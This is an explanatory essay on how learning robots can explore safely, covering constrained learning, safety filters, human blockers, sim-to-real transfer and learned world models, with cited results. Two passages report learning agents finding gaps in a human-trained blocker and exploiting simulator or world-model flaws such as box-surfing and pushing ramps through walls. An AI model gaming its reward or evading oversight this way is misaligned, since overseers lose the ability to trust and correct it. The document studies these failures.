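To explore safely, a robot learning to carry a full glass has to avoid movements that could do harm, but it is exploring partly to learn which movements those are. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for systems that learn without a world model. Such a system avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result.

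A robot can avoid some accidents by applying what it learned from similar objects. For example, a robot that has dropped a plastic cup may become more careful with wine glasses. But a steak knife has much the same shape, weight and grip as a butter knife, so practice with butter knives could teach a robot that steak knives are harmless. A world model lets the robot predict an accident before causing it, but only if the model has already learned about such accidents.

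So engineers have to give the robot some knowledge of danger before it starts exploring. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in what information engineers must supply and what happens when that information is wrong.

### Putting a price on harm

In constrained learning, engineers supply a cost signal, such as one point for each broken plate, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C$ is within the limit:

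$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a price, $\lambda$, for each unit of harm. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

After each batch of attempts, training compares the measured cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit and adjusts the price, with $\eta$ setting the size of the adjustment:

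$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

The robot can break the limit during training because the penalty for each broken plate, $\lambda$, rises only after the harm has happened. Suppose the table-clearing robot can rush, which takes 100 seconds and breaks 0.5 plates per dinner on average, or take care, which takes 200 seconds and breaks 0.05. It loses one point per second, and the limit is 0.1 plates per dinner. Taking care loses 100 more points but saves 0.45 plates, so it scores higher only once $\lambda$ is above 222. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 10, $\lambda$ rises by about 4 after each rushed dinner. The robot will rush through 56 dinners and break about 28 plates before it starts taking care. After that, $\lambda$ drifts down whenever the robot is careful, so the robot goes back to rushing at about one dinner in nine, which keeps the average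 number of broken plates at the limit.

Starting with a high penalty weight $\lambda$ would save most of those plates. But $\lambda$ multiplies the harm that the robot has learned to expect, which is zero for a kind of harm it has never recorded, so the penalty is also zero however large $\lambda$ is. The limit also applies to an average, so a robot that broke ten plates at one dinner and none at the next 99 would satisfy it.

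Researchers have mostly tested constrained learning in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each moment a robot spends in a hazard typically counts as one violation. The usual limit, which *ActSafe* (2024) takes from the original Safety Gym paper, is 25 violations per attempt, so a robot can spend 25 moments in hazards and still meet the standard.

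Even this generous limit proved hard to keep. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that a common Lagrangian method often broke its limits during training and became safe only in the long run. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a similar method kept breaking the limit even after its policy had settled, as did constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep each update within the limit.

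*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods become too unstable to earn a reasonable reward when the limit $d$ is 0. This may be partly because the measured cost can never be below 0, so the update rule can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. Every early accident then makes the robot permanently more cautious.

Zero safety violations was still a difficult target at the end of 2025. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a newer method designed to reach it on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym. In the paper's comparison, each method trains for 20 million time steps and can be ranked best on reward with a safety probability of only 50%. That threshold is too low for a robot learning from scratch beside people. Work on the Lagrangian also continues, as in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement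 Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

### Starting from what is already safe

*ActSafe* describes a stricter aim of keeping the expected cost within its limit during learning as well as afterwards. The robot may then try only policies it already has good reason to think are safe, which makes exploring much harder.

SafeOpt, an older method, shows how a robot can still make progress. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to drones with four rotors. Engineers supply one setting of the drone's controller that they know is safe, and a minimum acceptable performance, $J_{\min}$. The settings the drone may use are

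$$S = \{a : J(a) \ge J_{\min}\}$$

where $J(a)$ is the performance of setting $a$. The drone doesn't know this set at first. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how untested settings will perform, with a margin of error for each. SafeOpt counts a setting as safe when even a pessimistic prediction is good enough. It then picks out the safe settings that might turn out to be the best, or might allow it to enlarge the safe set, and tests the one it is least sure about.

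A robot could learn to carry a glass of water in a similar way. Suppose that at 0.2 metres per second the water stays 3 centimetres below the rim, and that engineers assume this margin shrinks by at most 1 centimetre for each extra 0.1 metres per second. Every speed up to 0.5 metres per second must then be safe. The robot tries 0.4 without spilling and measures a margin of 2.5 centimetres, which extends the safe range to 0.65.

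The safety of this method depends entirely on the assumption that the margin shrinks gradually. Water sloshes much higher when the robot's movements match the water's natural rhythm, so the robot could spill at 0.6 after two good results at lower speeds. Many injuries are also sudden. A blade one millimetre from a finger does no harm, but it cuts the finger if it moves two millimetres closer. For such dangers, engineers would have to measure something that changes gradually, such as the distance between the blade and the finger, so they must already know that blades near fingers are dangerous.

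In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead kept the robot out of situations it can't get back from. Many exploration methods simply favour states the robot has rarely visited. This works if the robot can always get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Most physical systems lack it and, as Moldovan and Abbeel point out, would break before exploring much. They therefore defined safe exploration as following only policies that preserve the ability to return. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no fast method can do it in every case, so they developed a faster method that guarantees safety but may explore less efficiently.

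*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas. The robot starts with some states and actions that engineers know are safe. It judges nearby ones by assuming that safety changes smoothly, and moves only to states that it judges safe and can get back from.

Testing whether a robot can undo an action would rule out smashing a plate, but not leaving a steak knife point-up in the dishwasher basket. The robot can always take the knife out again, but someone may reach in and get cut first. The robot also needs to know in advance which changes it can't reverse, because otherwise it would have to smash a plate to learn that the damage is irreversible.

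### Filters that overrule the robot

With a safety filter, engineers put their knowledge of danger in a separate component, and the policy can remain ignorant. Suppose they want a robot to stay at least 0.2 metres from a person who is standing still. Let $x$ be the distance between them in metres and $v$ the speed at which the robot approaches. The safety margin is

$$h(x) = x - 0.2$$

A control barrier function is a margin like this one, together with a rule that it may shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

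$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ sets how late the robot may leave its braking. The distance falls at speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$, and the rule becomes

$$-v \ge -\alpha(x - 0.2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le \alpha(x - 0.2)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metres per second from 1.2 metres away, but only 0.3 metres per second from 0.5 metres away, and it must stop at 0.2 metres. The filter reduces any higher speed the policy proposes to the limit and leaves lower speeds unchanged. If the robot always approaches as fast as the rule allows, its margin after $t$ seconds is $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h_0$ is the starting margin, so the margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

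The proof is sound for the true distance $x$, but the robot has only a measured distance. If its sensor reads 0.25 metres too far, the filter allows a speed of $x + 0.25 - 0.2$, or $x + 0.05$. The robot can then touch the person while moving at 5 centimetres per second, about 3.2 seconds after setting off from 1.2 metres away. Engineers could allow for the error by widening the margin to 0.45 metres, but the robot would then have to stay too far away to hand anyone a plate.

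The derivation also applies only to a person who is standing still. If someone half a metre away leans towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the allowed speed becomes $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, so the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres per second, which an arm bolted to a table may not be able to do.

A robot could also use a filter to correct unsafe actions while it learns. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained in simulation with such a filter, with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, with both, or with neither. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts of a flat space, where it had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

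| Trained with | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did very well with the filter on, but without it did worse than a policy trained with no protection at all. Because the filter had corrected its bad proposals before they could cause a collision, the policy never learned to stop making them. A robot may therefore not learn about danger while a filter keeps it safe. The policy trained with only a penalty did almost as well without a filter as the one trained with both, so most of the learning came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented accidents during training, though it also made the resulting policy a little more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances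 to the movement, success without a filter fell to 91.7% for the policy trained with both and to 87.6% for the one trained with only a penalty.

Yang and colleagues then trained a walking policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in the same way and ran it on the real robot with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without the safety terms. Yang and colleagues left the filter off because noisy position estimates make filters hard to run on real robots. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means the robot relies on learned behaviour instead of an enforced rule. They give no collision rate for the real robot.

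All the trial and error took place in simulation, so the G1 results don't show that a robot can explore safely in a room with people in it. They also depend on engineers having written a formula for each danger. The formula for avoiding an obstacle is easy to write, because the robot can treat the obstacle as a cylinder and measure the distance to it. Engineers could write one for knife points too, but only after someone had recognized that danger.

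### People who step in

A person can often recognise danger without a formula that defines it. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in which they labelled certain events catastrophic, such as shooting one's own defences in *Space Invaders*. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second model, the blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

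In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the system learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight. Catastrophes in *Road Runner* were more varied, and there the blocker cut the rate 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't eliminate them. A system trained to score points will tend to find any gaps in its blocker.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, they made the penalties larger than anything the system could gain, but it never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, they traced this to the system forgetting what it had learned once it had avoided the bad outcome for long enough. It then had to cause another catastrophe to learn it again. A child burnt by a stove usually stays wary of it, but a robot trained this way might not stay cautious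 even after causing harm, which is a good reason to leave the blocker in place.

The method needs a person who can recognise the danger and has time to act. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, and they could slow the game down, but a person supervising a robot can't slow down a falling glass. The amount of labour is also a problem. They estimated that other Atari games would need years of human attention.

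People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to take over when the robot had stalled. Their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do only 52% to 70% of the time. A robot that treats every intervention as a sign of danger will learn that stalling is dangerous, and it may miss harms that its supervisor didn't notice.

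Some newer methods aim to make exploration safer. *GAINS* (2026) treats the result of an intervention as a range of possible outcomes and has the robot choose actions by how well they do in the bad cases. It reports less unsafe exploration than earlier methods, with tests in simulation and on two real robot systems. *UniIntervene++* (2026) has software decide when to take over from a learning robot, what to do, and when to hand control back. A person can still override the software, so someone has to keep watching, though perhaps less closely.

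### Practice on real robots

In 2025 and 2026, several groups let real robots improve through practice, starting from vision-language-action models (VLAs) that could already do the tasks some of the time. Amin and colleagues had robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots got better at folding T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts. Nobody took over to correct them during these attempts, but people still had to label the results and reset the scene.

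Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, removed more of the human work. Their system, FIND, practises on whatever scene its last attempt left behind. A general-purpose AI model identifies which tasks are possible in that scene, favours those that the robot has been failing, and judges from before-and-after pictures whether each attempt succeeded. The tasks come in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. The researchers had therefore already limited the robot to tasks that it could usually undo, a job that Moldovan and Abbeel wanted an algorithm to do.

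Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, had robots practise only the steps that kept failing. Their system, PARTS, leaves the original VLA unchanged and learns small corrections to its movements. People decide in advance which movements it may correct and by how much. When picking up LEGO bricks with one arm, for example, it could adjust only how far the gripper opened.

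| Practice | Amount | Human help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box assembly, Amin and colleagues | Two rounds of 960 attempts | Corrections in 360 attempts per round, plus labels and resets | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Eight tabletop tasks, Fang and colleagues | 456 attempts in 6 hours | 30 rescues of the scene | 55% before, 71.9% after |
| Moving a cable between routers, Su and colleagues | 29 minutes | Resets when needed, no corrections | 50% before, 95% after |
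| Sorting LEGO bricks, Su and colleagues | 17 minutes | No corrections, automatic resets | 54% of bricks before, 82% after |

The success rates for Fang and colleagues are averages over five runs, while the counts of attempts and rescues come from a single run. The cable figures come from 20 tests before practice and 20 after, so the true rates could differ by several percentage points. But the improvements are large and took minutes or hours of practice. Physical trial and error works for skills that a robot can already partly perform.

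These results measure success, speed and human effort rather than harm, so it is much harder to judge how safe the practice was. A success rate doesn't show how often a robot caused harm, because some failures are harmless. In Amin and colleagues' espresso task, spilling the coffee counts as a failure, but so does taking longer than 200 seconds. Most of the failures in box assembly came from running out of time. Their robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, but it had finished practising by then, so the run is evidence of reliability rather than safe exploration.

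The robot in Fang and colleagues' run needed 30 rescues: 21 because it had dropped an object in an awkward position, 7 because it had got objects stuck together, and 2 because it had put something out of its own reach. Dropping a cube is only a nuisance, but if the robot had been practising with wine glasses, many of those 21 drops would have been breakages. The count also leaves out any drops after which the robot could carry on by itself.

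So the practice was probably harmless, but largely because people had given the robots sturdy objects and a competent policy to start from, and in PARTS and FIND had limited how far the robot could depart from that policy. Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robots mostly did what already seemed best and relied on chance variation and human corrections to find anything new. This makes practice safer, but it also means the robots were refining skills they already had rather than learning what is dangerous.

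Harm can be simple to record. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a cheap robot arm that moves a cube to a tray and back, and logged the time, joint movement and human help that each attempt used. In 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 27% of the running time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier session, the arm twice hovered just above the cube without grasping it, and would have kept trying indefinitely because its rule ignored what each attempt used. Telrandhe and Sharma propose subtracting the time, movement and help used from the value of practising. The same log could include a column for breakages, spills and unwanted contact.

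### Limiting what a mistake can do

Engineers can also accept that a learning robot will make mistakes and limit the harm those mistakes cause. Adults do this for infants when they let them fall on the floor but keep them away from the stairs. A weak, padded arm can't hit anyone hard whatever movement its policy selects, so this approach requires less knowledge of what might go wrong than any of the others.

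ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force of contact by body part. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes much of its guidance. The limits for a sustained squeeze include 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 newtons on the face. For most of the body, but not the face, the limit for a brief impact is twice as high. ISO 10218 also limits a robot to 0.25 metres per second while someone is manually controlling it from inside its fenced area.

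A force limit implies a speed limit. Treat a person's chest as a spring with stiffness $k$, and let $\mu$ be the effective mass of the collision, which combines the moving masses of the arm and the person. The energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, up to a peak force $F$:

$$\tfrac12\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If $\mu$ is 8 kilograms and $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre, a limit of 280 newtons allows the arm to move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. A lighter arm could move faster. The control barrier rule allowed 1.0 metres per second at 1.2 metres from a person, but that rule is meant to prevent contact. A careful engineer would also use the force limit, so that contact is tolerable if the sensor is wrong.

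The limits are meant for blunt contact between the robot and a person. A steak knife can cut with a few newtons, and a gentle robot can still pour hot soup into someone's lap. Engineers therefore have to control what the robot handles as well as how hard it pushes, for instance by letting it practise with plastic cups and cold water. But a real glass weighs more, slips differently and breaks, so the robot eventually has to learn to handle one without the protection of safer materials. Practising in a simulator is the extreme version of this approach, since nothing there can break.

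These standards suit humanoids poorly. An arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safe when it stops, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Sárosi's review found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, says the rules for humanoids working without fences are far from ready, although companies expect to deploy humanoids without fences within 18 months.

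### How many harmless trials are enough?

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 practice attempts and harms nobody. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of seeing no harm in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest harm rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

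For 3,000 attempts, $p$ is about 1 in 1,000. The robot may be much safer than that, but the trials don't show it. Even if all 456 attempts in Fang and colleagues' run were harmless, they would show only that the harm rate was below about 1 in 150.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 might be good enough for chipped mugs, but it would be terrible for injuries. Rachman and colleagues use a figure of 10,000 movements a day. If each attempt were a single movement, a robot moving that often could hurt someone ten times a day and still be consistent with the evidence.

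Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million harmless attempts. FIND made 76 attempts an hour, so one robot would need about four and a half years of nonstop work, but 100 robots could do it in just over two weeks. Large fleets therefore make such proof practical, provided the tests resemble the homes where the robots will work, since attempts in tidy laboratories would provide little evidence of safety in a kitchen with a toddler in it.

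The calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same, but every update changes the policy. A robot that has just learned to clear tables faster may also have learned to swing its arm closer to people's faces, so attempts made by an earlier policy are weak evidence about the current one. FIND updates its policy while it practises, so no version lasts long enough to test. Amin and colleagues instead collect a batch of attempts, retrain, and repeat, so a company could test each new version between rounds before letting it near anyone. At FIND's pace, showing that one version's harm rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 40 hours, more than six times as long as FIND's practice.

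## Does practice in simulation carry over to the real world?

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move when a robot pushes, lifts or drops them. A robot can drop hundreds of simulated glasses to learn which movements are harmful, without breaking a real one. The 28 or so plates that the table-clearing robot broke before it started taking care would have cost nothing in a simulator. Simulation is also fast, because computers can run thousands of simulated robots at once. For these reasons, it is the usual answer to the problem of dangerous exploration.

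Simulation makes only the learning safe. The robot must eventually handle real plates near real people, and its behaviour then depends on sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in a simulator and using it on a real machine.

### From the simulator to the robot

Engineers begin by copying the robot and its surroundings in simulation. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) does this for a cheap 3D-printed arm. Hickok scanned the room and made digital models of 138 household objects. About 60 of the models were based on photographs of real items, and Hickok tuned their simulated weight and other physical properties to match those items. The simulator updates the physics 240 times a second, and the policy controlling the arm acts 30 times a second.

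The policy then learns in the simulator, either by trial and error or by copying simulated demonstrations. Engineers test it there on objects and rooms that weren't in its training. They then run the same policy on the real robot, with real camera images and joint readings in place of simulated ones. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training there.

A policy trained in only one version of the world can come to depend on details that the simulator has slightly wrong. Engineers therefore use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties from one attempt to the next. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the whole range:

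$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m,\mu,\tau}\big[J(\pi;\, m, \mu, \tau)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected return in a simulator with masses $m$, friction $\mu$ and delay $\tau$ between a command and the movement. For a robot hand, *Sequential Dexterity* (2023) varied each object's mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value, and its size between 0.95 and 1.05 times. It also added noise to the sensor readings and movements.

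Suppose a glass of water weighs 3 newtons and the friction coefficient between the glass and the gripper pads is 0.3. A gripper that squeezes from both sides with force $F$ can support a weight of up to $2\mu F$, so it needs to squeeze with at least 5 newtons. A policy that practised only with this glass might squeeze just hard enough and drop any glass that is slightly wetter. If practice includes glasses up to 1.5 times as heavy, with as little as half the friction, the hardest case needs 15 newtons. The policy then has to squeeze harder or learn to tighten its grip when a glass slips.

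Because the formula takes an average, a robot can score well even if it fails in unusual conditions. Suppose a lighter grip saves enough time to gain 2 points per glass, but the robot drops the most slippery 2% of glasses and loses 50 points for each. The drops subtract only 1 point per glass on average, so training reinforces the lighter grip. Domain randomisation also covers only what engineers thought to vary. A thin wine glass might crack at 15 newtons, but if simulated glasses can't break, the robot isn't penalised for squeezing harder than that.

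### A robot hand and a walking humanoid

OpenAI showed this approach could work for difficult hand movements. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), its researchers trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested position. They then moved on to a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Their method, automatic domain randomisation, generated simulated conditions of increasing difficulty, so nobody had to choose the final ranges by hand. The policy had a memory and showed signs of adapting to the conditions it met while running.

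According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the system could cope with situations it had never met in training, such as someone prodding the hand with a stuffed giraffe. But it was far from reliable. In OpenAI's tests, the system solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time when it took 26.

Walking has transferred more smoothly. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a walking policy by trial and error on thousands of simulated humanoids, each with different physical properties. The simulated robots dealt with varied ground, trips, slips and shoves, and gathered years of practice in a few hours. The reward favoured moving like a human, keeping to the requested speed, saving power and staying upright. On the real robots, a separate controller corrected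 the motors' force about a thousand times a second, which made up for some of the simulator's errors.

Figure ran the policy on 10 real humanoids without further training. It did not report how often they fell, and it acknowledged that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. Yang and colleagues' humanoid learned to avoid obstacles in simulation and then avoided them on a real floor, which is further evidence that walking skills can transfer.

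### Transfer results in 2026

Handling objects is harder because small errors in contact and friction can decide whether a grip holds. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) reports one of the better results for trial and error. In simulation, a policy learned from camera images to pick up a single black cube 4 centimetres wide. On a real robot, it succeeded in 88.8% of trials with four objects that were not used in training, with 20 trials per object. The usual approach, which first trains a policy that is given the simulator's exact state and then trains a second policy to copy it from images, succeeded in only 50%.

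*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy that learned to pick up and place objects by copying simulated demonstrations. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations with varied rooms, lighting, textures, cameras and friction. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. A version with the design of the older model π0 scored 46.5% after training on the simulated data, so part of the lead came from the policy's design. The robot did worse at opening doors, succeeding in 2 of 9 trials, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

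Success in simulation can be a poor guide to success in the real world. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulated demonstrations to train a robot arm to take a retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. They tested it on a model abdomen. The full system masked everything in the camera image except the tool. Removing this mask barely changed performance in simulation but ruined it on the real robot.

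Two other studies also compared real and simulated success for policies trained on real data. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested two humanoid policies and found that the better one in simulation did worse in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) found that success rates for stacking dishes could be much lower in its simulator than in reality.

| Policy and task | Source | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
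|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hold of a retractor, with the mask | Wang and colleagues | 94% | 90% |
| The same task, without the mask | Wang and colleagues | 88% | 22% |
| Humanoid task, trained on simulated data | *Zero-HLM* | 39% | 35% |
| Humanoid task, trained on real data | *Zero-HLM* | 31% | 40% |
| Stacking dishes, π0 | *SimFoundry* | 34% | 100% |
| Stacking dishes, GR00T N1.6 | *SimFoundry* | 0% | 40% |

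A simulator can still be useful for choosing between policies. Hickok ran five policies on both the simulated and the real arm. The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked all five correctly.

The choice of vision software can also decide whether a skill transfers. *FetchMan* (2026) describes a humanoid, trained without real-world data, that walked to objects and grasped them in 73.3% of real trials. With different vision software, success fell from 67% to 42% in simulation and to zero on the real robot. At the low end, *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies on a real arm, and the best succeeded 25% of the time. That policy poured successfully in 3 of 10 trials and hung up a mug in 1 of 10.

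Practice in simulation can carry over to the real world, but a robot's success rate in simulation doesn't reliably predict its real one. The trials also mostly count completed tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, the robot grasped the retractor in 90% of trials but kept the wound properly open in only 78%.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the pedal bin

Building a simulator used to take a team of engineers, so a robot could practise only for tasks that someone had prepared. In October 2026 Google demonstrated a robot whose AI model, Argon, built a simulator for its task. Rao describes how Argon controlled a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to put drink cans in a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Spot has to stand on three legs to press the pedal, and it could easily fall over.

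Argon modelled the bin and its moving parts in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where it practised balancing on three legs. The real robot then pressed the bin's pedal with its front foot and dropped the can into the open bin. Argon had instructions to use two other AI agents as checkers, one for the position of the foot and one for the position of the hand above the bin.

The demonstration shows that a robot can rehearse a risky movement just before making it, which could be useful in homes that no engineer has visited. But Rao gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often the method works or how much the practice helped. Also, a person had already seen the difficult part and told Argon to check the foot before stepping down.

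### Practising inside a learned world model

A physics simulator calculates movement from equations that people wrote. A learned world model predicts it from recordings, often as video, so it can cover things that are hard to write equations for, such as a towel crumpling. A policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image. Another model can judge whether the task succeeded. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by trial and error in this way. It tests them on real robot arms and in the world model, where each attempt lasts up to 40 steps and a majority vote of five judgements by a vision-language model decides whether it succeeded.

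Argon has also used a world model, Google's video model Gemini Omni. Rao describes how Argon steered a pair of robot hands in the generated video until they arranged five Scrabble tiles to spell "ARGON". It wrote instructions, looked at the resulting frames and revised the instructions.

Researchers usually check a world model by comparing the success rates it predicts for several policies with their real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the world model was given the actions each policy had taken in the real session, so the policies didn't have to respond to its predicted images. They would have to do so when practicing in simulation. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's undirected play, reports a correlation of 0.88.

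Predictions can also correlate strongly with real results and still have a consistent error. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between real and predicted success rates for a model trained without extra examples of failure. The best-fit line was $y = 0.76x + 18.41$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the predicted one, both in per cent. On this line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time has a predicted success rate of 26%. Adding failures to the training data changed the line to $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, which lowers the prediction to about 19%.

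This optimism is common because most robot recordings show tasks going well. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it tested made tasks easier than they really were. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instructions described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even when they got overall success rates about right, they poorly predicted the stage at which a policy would fail.

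Adding failures doesn't always solve the problem. In one experiment in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), it made the model predict success less often, both for actions that failed and for actions that worked. A robot practising in such a model would get lower scores for every action, which wouldn't help it choose the safer one.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained models on 200 seconds of recordings in which a four-legged robot walked and never fell. Policies that learned inside these models either fell or stood still when run in a separate physics simulator; Singh used no real robot. The lack of recorded falls may not be the only cause, since the original developers used several hundred times as much data and their model produced policies that could walk.

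### How small errors add up

Even an accurate simulator can leave a lot of doubt about safety, because the robot takes many steps. Suppose the robot takes the same action from the same state in the simulator and in the real world. Let $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step.

Imagine running the two side by side, with their chance events matched as closely as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so they are still together after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Harm can happen in one and not the other only if they have separated. Therefore

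$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{harm})\big| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, then $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The exact expression gives 9.5 percentage points. So a robot that never hurts anyone in simulation could still hurt someone in nearly one in ten real runs.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the exact form to derive an upper bound on the error in a policy's predicted return, and show with a two-state example that no tighter bound is possible in general. In a similar example, if a simulated glass never slips but the real one slips with probability 0.001 at each step, the robot will drop it in 9.5% of real runs of 100 steps.

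The robot that Singh studied receives 50 commands a second, so 100 steps take only two seconds. At that rate, four minutes of clearing a table takes 12,000 steps, and $T\varepsilon$ is 12. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit is then too high to rule anything out.

The calculation describes a worst case, and real robots usually do much better. It gives a plate that lands a millimetre from its predicted position the same weight as one that smashes. A robot with a camera can also correct many small errors before they grow. This helps explain why skills transfer even without a mathematical guarantee. But a perfect record in simulation doesn't rule out the rare failures that matter for safety.

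In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) try to turn this reasoning into a guarantee. A robot learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to block actions that are too likely to lead to harm. To limit the error over $H$ steps to $\varepsilon'$, they require an error of at most $\varepsilon'/H$ at each step. The number of observations needed grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$, so reducing $\varepsilon'$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as much data. The proof also requires data on every action in every state, including harmful ones.

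Engineers can instead allow for the simulator's errors during training or test for them afterwards. *SPiDR* (2025) adds a safety allowance for the simulator's possible errors, though its proof assumes that the simulator is fairly accurate. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests each policy after simulated training and before full use. This test may need more real data when the simulator is less accurate or the policy has a smaller safety margin in simulation. Practice in simulation therefore reduces the need for real trials but doesn't remove it.

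### Learners that exploit a simulator's mistakes

Simulator errors do more damage when a policy learns to rely on them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) explains that trial-and-error learning searches for whatever earns the most reward, so it tends to find simulator errors that raise the reward. A simulator that models nearly every movement accurately can still produce a bad policy if it inaccurately models the movement that earns the most reward.

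*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of agents exploiting flaws in simulators. In one, simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

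Learners can exploit world models too. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, an agent practised avoiding fireballs inside a learned copy of the video game *Doom*. It found a way of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from shooting. This worked only because the copy was wrong about situations that were rare in its training data.

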